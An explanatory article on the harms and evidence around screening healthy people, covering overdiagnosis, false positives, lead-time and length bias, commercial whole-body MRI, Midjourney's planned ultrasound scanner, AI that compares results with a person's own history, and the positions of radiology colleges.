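# Overdiagnosis and incidental findings in AI-enabled mass medical screening

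## What can go wrong when healthy people are screened

Screening means testing people for a disease when they have no symptoms of it. The established way to do this is through an organised programme, which invites a defined group at set intervals, checks the quality of the tests and decides in advance what follows a suspicious result. Britain has such programmes for breast, bowel and cervical cancer, and for lung cancer in people aged 55 to 74 who smoke or used to. *Overdiagnosis* (Just and Lenza, 2025), an article for the charity Cancer Research UK, reports that the committee advising the British health services has judged that the benefits of all four outweigh the harms.

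Outside these programmes, companies such as Prenuvo and Ezra sell whole-body MRI to adults who feel well. The scan usually covers the body from the head to mid-thigh, without injected contrast. Axios' *Full-body MRIs* (2025) reports prices from $499 to $4,500 and 150,000 scans at Prenuvo since 2018. Buyers hear little about the risks. *Magnetic lure of MRI scans* (Schwitzer, 2026) describes a study of 11 Australian websites that promote the scans. The study found 188 statements of possible benefit and 14 of possible harm, and five of the sites did not mention harm. Hospitals can also use AI to look for further diseases on scans that a doctor ordered for another reason, which is called opportunistic AI screening.

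AI can contribute to screening in three ways. First, it can read images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which radiologists working with AI found at least as many cancers as before, while calling back fewer women and spending less time. Second, AI can help produce images. National Geographic reports that Ezra's software sharpens MRI pictures, and *The Other Side of Bayes* (Shaywitz, 2026) describes a more ambitious approach from New York University. Daniel Sodickson's group there used a person's earlier scan to reconstruct a new one from far less fresh data, which could make scans quicker and the machines less specialised. Third, AI can combine results over time, comparing a new image with the same person's earlier images, blood tests and medical history. Each of these uses lowers the cost of scanning one more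 healthy person. Most of the problems that may follow for that person predate AI and already have medical names.

### False alarms, stray findings and harmless cancers

A false positive is a result that suggests a disease which further tests rule out. Time's *The Dangers of Hunting for Cancer*, by the surgeon Marty Makary, describes a man whose full-body CT scan showed a cyst on his pancreas. About 3% of people have such cysts, which rarely cause trouble, but the size and appearance of his did not make clear what to do. He lost sleep over it, his marriage suffered, and he chose surgery. The cyst turned out to be harmless, and the operation left him with a debilitating complication. Ordinary inflammation can also cause a false positive. Cleveland Clinic explains that a suspicious patch in the prostate on a full-body MRI can lead to a urologist visit, a blood test and a biopsy, and that the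 patch may not contain cancer.

An incidental finding is an abnormality found by a test that was not done to look for it. If it is a lump or mass, doctors often call it an incidentaloma. William Casarella, a radiologist at Emory University, had a CT scan of his colon, which was normal, but the scan also showed a kidney lesion, a two-centimetre mass in the liver and several nodules in the lungs. Harriet Hall, a physician, recounts what followed in Science-Based Medicine. A second CT scan showed that the kidney lesion was a harmless cyst. A needle biopsy of the liver mass produced dead tissue and no diagnosis. Surgeons then collapsed his right lung, cut out three wedges of it, and found the remains of histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that in his case needed no treatment. He had four weeks of disability, lasting chest pain and a total bill of over $50,000. Hall calls the case atypical, but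 it illustrates a cascade, the chain of further tests, visits and procedures that one finding sets off. With whole-body MRI, the line between a positive result and an incidental finding blurs because the scan is not meant to detect any one disease.

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have harmed the person if nobody had found it. Another article in Time follows a man named Mold, whose blood had a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors use as a sign of possible prostate cancer. He knew the limits of the test, so before retaking it he avoided sex and took antibiotics, which should have lowered the level if he had no cancer. The level was still high, and a biopsy found cancer. Prostate cancer often grows slowly, and some men choose to have it monitored instead of treated. Mold weighed living with cancer for forty more years against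 treatment that could end his sex life. His cancer may have been harmless, but nobody could tell him whether it was.

A biopsy exposes a false positive, because a pathologist can see in the tissue whether cancer is there. It cannot expose an overdiagnosis, because the tissue is cancerous either way, and whether the cancer is harmless depends on how fast it would have grown and how long the person would have lived in any case. An overdiagnosis can be confirmed in an individual only if the person goes untreated and dies of something else, which rarely happens because doctors treat most of the cancers they find. Proto (2015) describes a woman of 46 who wrote of her gratitude for the mammogram that found a tiny lesion called ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread out of the milk duct. She had the lump removed, then had dozens of radiation treatments, and faced five years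 of a hormonal drug. The mammogram may have saved her life, or she may not have needed any of the treatment, and she cannot find out which.

Evidence for overdiagnosis has to come from groups rather than from individual patients. Some comes from autopsies. *Improving Quality by Doing Less* (2015) cites a study of trauma victims in Detroit in which pathologists found prostate cancer in 45% of the men in their fifties and nearly 70% of those in their sixties, far above the share of men who ever die of it. The rest comes mostly from cancer registries, where overdiagnosis appears as a steep rise in cases with no matching change in deaths, as in South Korea after hospitals began to offer cheap thyroid scans. Wang and colleagues found that estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening ranged from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design. The definition is also disputed. *Do health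 professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) notes that some writers also count any diagnosis that does a patient more harm than good. Cancer Research UK and the US National Cancer Institute use the narrower definition, which covers only the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused harm.

Overdiagnosis is a common cause of overtreatment, which is treatment that cannot help the person. In 1994 Renée Pellerin, a Canadian health journalist, had surgery for a small mass in one half of her thyroid and woke to find the whole gland had been removed. She then had radioactive iodine, with three days of isolation, and spent twenty years on too high a dose of replacement hormones. In 2016 experts decided that one type of contained thyroid tumour should no longer be called cancer. Relich (2017), in *Overtreated*, reports that the pathologist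 who led the change read Pellerin's file and thought her tumour had probably been of that type, though he could not be sure without the tissue. Screening had not found her tumour, but tumours found by screening can also be overtreated. A doctor can spare the patient an operation by watching an overdiagnosed cancer instead of removing it, but Piessens and colleagues point out that watching brings its own anxiety and repeated tests, and often ends in treatment anyway.

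### Why most alarms are false when a disease is rare

Two numbers describe how well a test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A patient with a positive result will want to know how likely it is to be right, which can't be worked out from these two numbers alone. This likelihood is called the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. It depends on both the test and how common the disease is among the people tested.

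Shaywitz gives the standard example of 10,000 people screened for a disease that affects one in 1,000, using a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Ten people have the disease, and the test flags practically all of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 people who do not have it, or about 100 people.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 10 | 100 | 110 |
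| Negative result | 0 | 9,890 | 9,890 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only ten of the 110 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. The formula makes it easy to see which improvements matter. Perfect sensitivity would lift the 9% only to 9.1%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would lift it to about 50%, and so would keeping the original test and offering it only to a group in which one person in 100 has the disease. That second route is open to a programme that invites only smokers and former smokers. A company that scans anyone who can pay has mostly given it up.

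The table also shows how much reassurance a clear result gives. Before the test, each person had a 99.9% chance of being free of the disease, and a clear result raises that to about 99.999%. The table does not account for overdiagnosis. It counts a harmless cancer as a true positive, so some of the ten correct alarms may not help the people who receive them.

### Why longer survival proves little

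A true positive result helps a patient only if early treatment works better than late treatment would have. Patients nearly always live longer after a diagnosis by screening than after a diagnosis from symptoms, but this would be true even if screening were useless, so the comparison can't show whether early treatment helped.

Lead-time bias can make screening appear to prolong life when it only brings diagnosis forward. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a man who sees a doctor about a cough at 67, learns that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer at 60 and he had still died at 70, he would have lived ten years after diagnosis instead of three. In a group of men like him, the earlier diagnosis would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer. Steve Barclay cited a survival figure when he defended lung screening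 as Britain's health secretary, saying that patients diagnosed early were nearly 20 times more likely to live another five years. Medical Xpress (2023) accepted the number but questioned its use, because part of the gap comes from better treatment results and part only from measuring survival from an earlier date.

Length bias is less familiar, but *The screening mammography paradox* argues that in breast cancer, at least, it matters more. Tumours differ in how long a scan could detect them before they cause symptoms. This period may last years for a slow tumour and months for a fast one, so a scan on any given day mostly catches slow ones. Suppose that 100 fast and 100 slow tumours arise in a population every year, and that a scan can detect the fast ones for six months before symptoms begin and the slow ones for four years. On any one day there are 50 fast tumours and 400 slow ones to find.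 Suppose also that 20% of people with fast tumours and 90% of people with slow ones live five years, whatever their doctors do. Without screening, equal numbers of patients are diagnosed with each type, and their overall five-year survival is 55%. Among the 450 people whose tumours are found in a single round of scanning, it is 82%, even though the scan extended nobody's life.

Overdiagnosis is an extreme form of length bias, in which screening finds a tumour that grows so slowly it would never have caused symptoms. In the Institute's example, 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years. Screening then also finds harmless cancers in 2,000 other people, all of whom are alive after five years. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 80% (2,400 of 3,000 patients), although the same 600 people have died.

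Many doctors mistake better five-year survival for proof that a screening test saves lives. In a study that presented 412 American doctors with two imaginary screening tests, 76% made this mistake. The doctors were three times more likely to recommend a test when shown survival figures than when shown the figures for deaths, which would have justified recommending it.

Individual success stories have the same weakness. Andrea Schaffer bought a Prenuvo scan for her 44th birthday, and it showed a brain tumour, which follow-up tests confirmed as cancer. Surgeons removed it and it has not come back. She has good reason to be glad of the scan, but as Axios points out, people in her position cannot know how things would have gone without one. She had already lost her sense of smell, probably because of the tumour, and that might have led to a diagnosis later, though it is impossible to know whether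 that would have been too late.

### Counting deaths instead

A randomised trial avoids these distortions. Researchers randomly assign people to screening or usual care, then count how many in each group die of the disease. They can measure survival from the date of assignment instead of diagnosis, as *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes, so earlier diagnosis alone does not make survival look longer. Random assignment spreads fast-growing and slow-growing tumours evenly between the groups. Harmless cancers increase the number of patients, but they do not make the death rate look lower, because researchers divide deaths by everyone in the group and not just those diagnosed.

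The National Lung Screening Trial compared low-dose CT scans with chest X-rays in heavy smokers. After about seven years, 1.7% of the X-ray group and 1.3% of the CT group had died of lung cancer. This can fairly be described as a relative reduction of 20%, as the National Cancer Institute does, or as about four fewer deaths per 1,000 people. Absolute gains from screening are small because few people die of any one cancer.

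Which deaths to count is less settled. Cirillo (2024), in *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection*, points out that cancer treatment can kill, for instance through heart failure years after chemotherapy, and that a count of cancer deaths alone misses these deaths. A count of all deaths includes them, but deaths from other causes may then obscure a real benefit from screening for a single cancer. Cirillo thinks counting all deaths makes more sense for tests that look for many cancers at once, and the same reasoning seems to apply to whole-body scans.

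Trials of this kind are slow, and Prenuvo's chief executive, Andrew Lacy, told Axios that collecting enough data to show better survival would probably take decades. Researchers therefore look for earlier signs. A common one is stage shift, in which a larger share of the cancers found are at an early stage and a smaller share are at a late stage, after they have spread. Cirillo warns that this shift can mislead unless the number of late cancers also falls. If a population has 100 cancers a year, 50 of them late, and screening adds 100 harmless early ones, the late share drops from 50% to 25%, but 50 people still have advanced cancer. Cirillo cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, that found a fall in late cancers to be a reasonable stand-in for a fall in deaths for lung cancer and possibly for breast cancer. Cirillo doubts that it works for prostate cancer.

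Another early sign is the interval cancer, a cancer found between a negative screen and the next planned one. Most interval cancers cause symptoms, so few can be overdiagnoses, and a drop in their number is better evidence than a rise in detections. Wang and colleagues report that adding MRI to two-yearly mammograms for women with extremely dense breasts cut interval cancers from about 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens. This drop does not establish whether those women lived longer. The MRI scans also produced around 80 false positives per 1,000 screens.

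## The case for cheap, repeated scans of healthy people

Companies already sell whole-body scans without waiting for trials that may take decades. Prenuvo now offers yearly memberships, which make the scan a recurring purchase. The cheapest costs $1,199 and includes a focused scan and a set of blood tests, according to AuntMinnie's *Prenuvo prices new whole-body MRI scan memberships*. A whole-body scan with more detailed blood tests costs $2,499 a year, and for nearly $5,000 members also get a brain health assessment and a body composition analysis. Ezra, now part of the blood-testing company Function Health, competes on price. A blogger at Aging with Strength who tried both companies found Prenuvo almost $1,000 more expensive for a similar scan. Prenuvo's price included a consultation with a clinician, while Ezra used an outside firm for the scanning.

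Newer sellers are joining them. Fitnescity Health began selling whole-body MRI across the United States in November 2026 for $995 to $2,995, and Imaging Technology News' *Fitnescity Health Offering Whole-Body MRI Nationwide* (2026) reports that other health platforms can offer the scan inside their own apps. Neko Health opened a clinic in Manhattan in September and charges $499 for an hour's assessment without MRI. Move the Needle's *Body scans* (2026) reports that the assessment uses cameras to photograph the skin, lasers to measure the tiny movements of a heartbeat, and blood tests, and that a clinician discusses the results with customers before they leave. Britain also has a booming private market, helped by celebrity endorsements. Marshall's *Celebrity-endorsed whole body MRI scans* (2026) quotes an actress who recommended Ezra's MRI and CT scan on Instagram as "radiation-free", although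 CT uses X-rays.

At these prices, most customers are well off. Eric Verdin, who researches ageing, told National Geographic that he expects the cost of a full-body MRI to fall, and one company hopes to replace MRI with something far cheaper.

### The Midjourney scanner

Midjourney, previously known for software that generates images from text, announced a full-body ultrasound scanner in June 2026. The person being scanned stands on a platform that sinks into a pool at about five centimetres a second, passing through a ring of sensors. The ring is designed to have half a million sensors, each of which both emits and records sound. Sound waves change shape where density or stiffness changes, such as between fat and muscle, and computers use the recorded waves to reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the body. Midjourney aims for scans that take no more than 60 seconds and show detail finer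 than a millimetre.

The sensors come from Butterfly Network, which makes handheld ultrasound devices. Engadget's *Midjourney, the AI image generator, is developing a full-body ultrasonic scanner* reports that Midjourney signed an exclusive licence for Butterfly's ultrasound chips in November 2025. Each scanner uses 40 Butterfly modules, and Butterfly expects up to $74 million from the deal over five years, according to AuntMinnie's *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly*.

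The machine that existed in June was much more modest, taking around 20 minutes per scan with far fewer sensors than planned, according to HotHardware's *Midjourney Aims To Build A Full Body Scanner To Create Digital Twins* (2026). ICT&Health's *Midjourney announces spa-like body scanner for 2027* notes that the company had not published any peer-reviewed studies of it. Ultrasound also travels badly through bone and air, so the scanner may not be able to image the brain, the lungs and much of the bowel, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*.

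Midjourney plans to open its first scanners to the public around the end of 2027, in a San Francisco spa with saunas and cold plunges, where the scan would be incidental to a pleasant visit. The scanners will start by mapping body composition, because the company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can offer diagnoses. Midjourney plans to expand to more cities in 2028, and by 2031 it hopes to have over 50,000 scanners with a capacity of a billion scans a month. That is 20,000 scans per machine per month, or about one every two minutes, day and night. At the prototype's speed, the fleet could do only about a tenth as many.

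Midjourney also thinks it is "completely possible" that enough early imaging could avoid 30% of all deaths and 50% of all healthcare costs. Its announcement includes no study or calculation to support either number. The 30% figure can only refer to deaths postponed, and the company does not say for how long.

The case for scanning healthy people rests on four arguments, none of which depends on this forecast or this machine. The people who make these arguments do not all agree with one another.

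### Ignoring what is not worth chasing

In its announcement, Midjourney tells readers that they want as much health data as they can get, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Doctors reply that more data leads to more biopsies. But the injury comes from what people decide to do about a scan, not from the image itself, and they could decide to do nothing. In decision theory, free information cannot worsen the expected outcome for someone who uses it rationally, because that person can always ignore it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*, Alexander asks why patients can't just commit to investigating the most obviously bad findings and ignore the rest.

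His rough estimates allow a worked example. They put the harm of a biopsy, including the worry, at 0.05 of a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a unit equal to one year of life in full health. They also suppose that of every ten people whose biopsies reveal cancer, four benefit from the early discovery, by about four QALYs each. Finding one cancer is then worth 1.6 QALYs on average, and a biopsy does more good than harm if

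chance of cancer × 1.6 > 0.05,

which is true when the chance is above about 3%. A patient with a spot that has a 10% chance of being cancer should have the biopsy. A patient whose spot has a 1% chance should leave it alone, or look again later. The sum leaves out money, and it leaves out the harm of treating cancers that would never have mattered. Including them would raise the threshold, but the argument would still hold, because patients would simply ignore more of what they saw.

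Prostate screening offers some support for the idea that the harm comes from the response to a finding. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against the PSA blood test. In 2018 it changed its advice for men aged 55 to 69 and left the choice to each man and his doctor. The test had not changed, and Geiger, in *Everyone Has Something*, attributes the new advice to more doctors monitoring low-risk cancers instead of operating at once. Geiger would also like scan reports to give the probability that a finding is cancer instead of calling it "abnormal", since a patient can weigh a 1% risk more calmly.

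The argument works only if radiologists can attach a fairly reliable probability to each finding. Enough dangerous findings must also clear the threshold before they cause symptoms, or a strict threshold would make the scan safe but nearly useless. Patients and doctors also have to keep to the threshold, and Alexander has doubts about this. A patient who learns of a large mass in his brain will probably insist on an investigation, and a doctor who refuses has to imagine explaining that in court. One hope is that an AI system could make the decision without the influence of lawsuits or anxious patients. Alexander replies that regulation usually gives doctors the final say, and they may bring back the biases that the system was supposed to prevent.

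### Counting more than cancer

Existing screening programmes look for only a few diseases. University of Chicago research cited by National Geographic found that standard screening tests detect about 14% of cancers. The share was 77% for prostate cancer and 61% for breast cancer, but only 3% for lung cancer. Many cancers, such as kidney cancer, have no routine screening test, and Prenuvo presents this as a main reason to scan the whole body. The company also argues that its scans are not only for cancer.

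Prenuvo made this second point in *Letter to the Editor* (Patel, Brook and Durand, 2026), which it posted on its website on 9 June. The letter replies to "Elective MRI Screening of the General Public—Buyer Beware", a critical article that the radiologists Davenport and Reeder published in the medical journal JAMA in May 2026. Patel, Brook and Durand are Prenuvo executives, and the letter discloses that they draw salaries from the company and hold stock options or equity in it.

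Patel and colleagues say that Davenport and Reeder rely too heavily on the failures of screening for ovarian and thyroid cancer. Those programmes each looked for one rare disease in one organ. A whole-body scan may also show fatty liver, fibroids in the womb, and aneurysms (weak, bulging stretches of artery that can burst). Some of these conditions are very common in middle age. Their letter cites a study of 2,500 adults in which 36% had a potentially relevant incidental finding, and cancers made up less than 6% of the findings. They conclude that the high rate of follow-up after whole-body scans reflects the combined yield from many organs, not an excess of false positives.

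Suppose, as a made-up example, that a scan has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both a cancer that 1% of people have and fatty liver, which 25% have. Among 1,000 people, the results would be as follows.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Fatty liver | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| Both together | 234 | 174 | 57% |

Patel and colleagues are right that nobody can infer the 57% from the rate of cancer alone. However, the better average doesn't help a person whose scan suggests cancer, since that result still has only an 8% chance of being correct. Looking for more things also gives each person more chances of a false alarm. Shaywitz recalls an old calculation about genetic tests: if a panel contains 10,000 independent tests and each wrongly flags one healthy person in 10,000, more than 60% of the people tested will get at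 least one false positive.

The argument therefore depends on the other findings being valuable in themselves. Finding an aneurysm early can clearly help if surgeons can repair it before it bursts. Finding fatty liver helps if the patient then loses weight or gets treatment, and would not have done so after a cheaper test or a doctor's ordinary advice. Many fibroids never cause trouble, and a woman may gain nothing from hearing about hers. Prenuvo's executives answer that customers want exactly these findings, and that the company supports customers with education, a review after the scan and advice on follow-up. That is a fair reason to let people buy the scan, but it is not evidence that the findings improve their health.

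The letter also disputes where the burden of proof lies. It accepts that a lack of evidence for harm does not show that whole-body MRI is harmless, but it objects to filling the gap with evidence of harm from older programmes. It calls for new ways of judging scans that look for many diseases at once. This defence only works if a scan may be sold before anyone has shown that it helps. People who think the seller should prove the benefit first will not be reassured that the harms are also uncertain.

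Prenuvo has started to gather its own evidence. In September it launched a research network built on its collection of scans, as Imaging Technology News' *New Research Network Helps Track Disease Patterns with Whole-Body MRI* (2026) reports. To address concerns about anxiety, it also presented a study at a large radiology conference. Some of its patients, surveyed about 14 months after their scans, said that the benefits outweighed the worry, according to Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026). People who choose to have such a scan may cope better with uncertain results than those who avoid it, so the finding may not apply to the general public.

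### Scanning often enough to see change

A single scan can show a spot but not whether it is changing. A spot that looks the same on three yearly scans is much less worrying than one that has doubled in size. Some supporters therefore see frequent scanning as a solution to false alarms, even though more scans might be expected to cause more of them.

Geiger adds an economic reason. A customer who pays $2,000 for a scan every few years expects a full account of what it showed, so the company lists every cyst and spot. If scans were cheap and frequent, the company would have less reason to report everything and would naturally report what had changed since the last scan. Follow-up could also become cheaper, because doctor and patient could often wait for the next regular scan instead of arranging an extra one or a visit to a specialist. On this view, mass scanning has a bad record because the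 tests were rare and expensive and had to provide an answer on the day.

Prices could plausibly fall. Alexander, who is otherwise sceptical of Midjourney's scanner, accepts that its chips and sensors should become cheap more easily than the giant magnets in MRI machines. The historical claim is weaker, because the thyroid scans that led to so much overdiagnosis in South Korea were themselves cheap. A supporter can reply that doctors there could have monitored what they found instead of treating it, but in that case the problem was how doctors responded to the test, not its price.

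Frequent scanning also depends on telling dangerous growths from harmless ones by how they change. Alexander compares the inside of the body with the skin, where harmless new pimples and warts appear all the time. If the same happens in other organs, a monthly scan will keep finding new growths that are harmless even though they are getting bigger. He also notes that the first scan can find everything that has built up over a lifetime, while the next can find only what has appeared since, so each later scan probably does less good than the first. Later scans should produce fewer new false alarms too, which is why supporters care so much about the price of each extra scan.

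### Comparing people with their own past

Shaywitz, Price and Sodickson (2026) make the most careful version of the case in *Context-aware monitoring*, a comment in npj Digital Medicine. They accept that testing healthy people for rare diseases produces mostly false alarms. But they argue that Bayes' theorem, which explains the problem, also suggests a solution, because each test result becomes the starting point for interpreting the next. If earlier scans, blood tests and medical history already make cancer unlikely, a doubtful new image should cause less alarm.

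Doctors already compare new scans with old ones, but they often lack the old ones, and nobody can keep years of images and hundreds of measurements in mind at once. Shaywitz and colleagues think AI could routinely check whether a result is unusual for that person, whereas a standard reading is based on what is unusual for people in general. In an example Shaywitz takes from Price's work with stored blood samples, a woman's level of a cancer-related protein was within the normal range but had jumped well above her own earlier level, and it rose again before doctors diagnosed breast cancer. The analysis covered only three people and looked back from known cancers, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

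*Context-aware deep learning using individualized prior information reduces false positives* (Umapathy, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), from Sodickson's group, describes an AI model trained on prostate scans and blood tests collected from 28,342 patients over nearly a decade. Using only the latest visit, the model wrongly flagged 51% of patients who did not have a significant cancer. With up to three earlier scans and other clinical data, it wrongly flagged 24% and still caught most of the significant cancers. The patients all came from one centre and had all had prostate scans, so the result may not apply to screening healthy people.

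Two of the three people who wrote the npj comment have ties to companies that could profit from the idea. Price is chief scientific officer of the health company Thorne, and Sodickson is chief medical scientist of Function Health, though Shaywitz says Sodickson joined after they had written the paper. The three still make much more cautious claims than Midjourney does. They say that clinical benefit is still unproven, call for prospective studies, and warn that data from consumer health companies come disproportionately from wealthier people.

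They also note that repeating a test helps less when the same quirk of the body or the machine causes the same error every time, so the AI needs different kinds of evidence that are not all wrong in the same cases. Even then, fewer false positives would not mean less overdiagnosis, because a harmless cancer may well show up as a change from the person's earlier results. Geiger hopes that AI will identify harmless findings confidently enough that fewer of them frighten patients. But to learn which cancers are harmless, a system needs records of untreated cancers, and these are scarce.

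Alexander's best case for Midjourney is that it is betting on a future AI that can make such distinctions. A chain of spas could collect more ultrasound images than any hospital, and an AI trained on them might learn to read them better than any radiologist. But the company would first have to persuade huge numbers of people to have scans that are, for now, worse than MRI. By the time AI is that good, he suggests, it may have improved MRI just as much, or cured cancer well enough that nobody needs a yearly scan for it.

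## The case for trials first and the case for supervised use

Davenport and Reeder, the radiologists whose JAMA article provoked Prenuvo's letter, think healthy people should not pay for whole-body scans until trials show a benefit. MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* reports that Davenport supports mammograms, colonoscopies and other tests backed by trial evidence, and that he accepts people's right to make their own medical decisions. He says nearly every health system can do the same scan, so the companies are really selling "a willingness to ignore baseline risk in the decision to screen".

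### Why the seller should prove it first

The argument starts from the fact that serious disease is rare among people who feel well. Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial* reports Davenport and Reeder's comparison with colon cancer, which doctors do not screen for in healthy 20-year-olds because screening at that age would hurt more people than it helped. Whole-body MRI finds cancer in one or two of every 100 adults, and the two radiologists expect most of those cancers to be either low-risk or already too advanced to treat. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *‘Buyer beware’ of whole-body MRI scans, cautions Scott Reeder in prominent op-ed*, a useful test has to catch important disease "within a window in which early intervention creates a better outcome".

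Uncertain findings are also hard to ignore. Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans* cites the JAMA article's estimate that three in ten scans show something uncertain. Harmless, slow-growing and dangerous growths often look the same on MRI, so radiologists may be unable to give the reliable probabilities that Alexander's threshold requires. Davenport adds that a firm diagnosis may take years or never come, and that people begin to think of themselves as patients in the meantime.

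*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who put off the follow-up scan that radiologists had recommended for a 2.1-centimetre kidney lesion, which was either a cyst with blood in it or a solid mass. A year later the lesion measured 3.6 centimetres, and surgeons removed part of the kidney and found cancer. Nobody can say whether the delay did any harm, but a doctor who remembers that case will find it hard to tell the next patient to forget about a similar lesion.

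Investigation and treatment carry their own risks. The physician John Mandrola describes a person whose heart scan happened to show a lung nodule. The person nearly died during the biopsy, and the nodule was not cancer. Davenport and Reeder cite a trial of ovarian cancer screening in which doctors diagnosed 212 cancers in the screened group and more than 1,000 women had unnecessary surgery, yet screening did not reduce deaths. Davenport puts the complication rate of such surgery at around 15%, which would mean at least 150 women had complications. The trial shows that screening can do substantial harm even when it finds real cancers, but it did not test whole-body MRI, which might be better or worse at distinguishing harmless cysts from dangerous ones.

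No outcome data exist to weigh against these risks. Dan Durand, Prenuvo's chief medical officer, told MedCity News that the company has published 50 papers, but none of them is a randomised trial that measures deaths. Davenport doubts that the companies want one, because if a trial succeeded, insurers would have to cover the scan and its price would collapse, and if it failed, nobody would buy the scan. His first point is debatable, since a company might accept a lower price in return for millions of insured customers. Cost may be the bigger obstacle. Otis Brawley, an oncologist at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that a trial would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and take 10 to 30 years, and doubts that small screening companies could pay for it.

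Davenport and Reeder conclude that the seller should have to prove the benefit. Davenport compares the scans with the new weight-loss drugs, which celebrities also promote. The drugs' makers had to show in clinical trials that their products worked before they could sell them, while sellers of diagnostic tests face no such requirement. Durand replies that the critics mistake a lack of proof of benefit for proof that there is none. However, a person who feels well and skips the scan takes on no new risk, so it seems fair to ask for evidence from those who propose scanning. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and researcher at Brown University, also points out that much of the cost of following up an ambiguous finding falls on the wider health system rather than on the buyer.

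Durand also asks whether anyone would have mammography today if critics had written like this about it in the 1980s. The comparison does not help him much, because researchers in New York had begun a randomised trial of mammography in 1963, and by the 1980s supporters and critics had trial results to argue about.

Davenport and Reeder argue that the scans are "unproven" and that "the harms likely outweigh the benefits". The first claim is hard to dispute. They infer the second mostly from programmes that looked for one disease at a time. Mehrotra, who would not recommend the scans either, calls net harm his "hypothesis or guess".

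The main difficulty with waiting for trials is that they may never happen. Mehrotra wants the US National Institutes of Health to fund the research. Schwitzer quotes the journalist and academic Ray Moynihan and a co-author, who suggest allowing the scans only within long-term randomised trials. Anyone who wanted a scan would then have to accept the chance of being assigned to the group that does not get one, and demand for scans would produce evidence about the scans. Some people would presumably go abroad for a scan instead.

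Mandrola, in *Body Scanning and Philosophy*, takes the argument further. He repeats the arithmetic of rare diseases, but thinks the deeper mistake is to believe that medicine can solve every problem if doctors do more. He borrows Thomas Sowell's distinction between an "unconstrained" vision, in which people look for ideal solutions, and a "constrained" one, in which there are only trade-offs. In Mandrola's experience, a patient may survive a heart attack and die of pancreatic cancer a year later, so looking for one hidden disease can change little. He advises people to wear a seatbelt, take new symptoms seriously and otherwise not pursue health at all. Davenport and Reeder's case does not depend on this more sweeping position, which would count against much of the organised screening they support.

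### Where the professional bodies stand

The American College of Radiology (2023) found too little evidence to recommend total-body screening for people with no symptoms, risk factors or relevant family history. It knew of no documented evidence that such screening prolongs life or is cost-efficient, and it was concerned that vague findings would lead to unnecessary tests and expense. It said it would continue to monitor the research.

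The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists issued a position statement on whole-body MRI in 2024. According to *Screening Pathways*, a guide from the New Zealand imaging provider Pacific Radiology, the college does not support using the scan to screen people without symptoms, except those who have a known cancer or an inherited syndrome that makes cancer likely. As the college's president, John Slavotinek told AusDoc (*Doctors selling whole-body MRIs respond to medical college’s condemnation*) that the trade was "driven by commercial interests and marketing, not clinical need". A doctor who offers the scans replied that the college had overlooked changes in patients' behaviour and in patterns of disease. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends body scans only to investigate symptoms and under a doctor's direction.

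None of these bodies appears to have changed its position in 2026. Davenport and Reeder wrote in May that no major medical society recommended the scan for the general population. In July the Radiological Society of North America still cited the American college's 2023 statement, and in December Schwitzer quoted that statement and the Australasian one as current. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, is reviewing the subject, which could give the colleges a reason to reconsider.

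National practice varies more than professional opinion. Thomas Kwee, a radiologist at the University of Groningen, said in RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* that the Netherlands does not allow whole-body MRI screening of healthy people, because nobody has proved that it helps. Japan and Singapore have embraced it. Health Canada warned as early as 2003, in *It's Your Health*, that private whole-body screening by MRI or CT had health risks and no proven benefit. The market has grown anyway, and supporters of supervised scanning start their argument from that growth.

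### Scanning under supervision at Weill Cornell

Preethi Guniganti, a radiologist at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York, told RSNA that patients are getting whole-body MRI "by the droves". She argues that radiologists can either leave the scans to others who may do them badly, or offer them and do the best they can. Doximity's *Whole-Body MRI Is Here, Whether We Like It Or Not*, an essay by a physician, similarly argues that while doctors debate guidelines in committees, patients have already decided that they want the information. People who hold this view can accept nearly everything Davenport and Reeder say about the evidence, but they disagree about what radiologists should do in the meantime.

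Weill Cornell's programme is one example of supervised use. Before the scan, a nurse practitioner calls the patient to explain what MRI can and cannot detect. The nurse explains that the scan can produce false positives, that it has no proven effect on deaths in people at average risk, and that nobody knows how often to repeat it. The nurse also warns that a finding could raise the price of life insurance or lead an insurer to refuse cover. Weill Cornell does not require written consent, whereas Prenuvo and Ezra make customers sign an electronic form about incidental findings. A conversation probably informs people better than a form they may not read, though it leaves less of a record.

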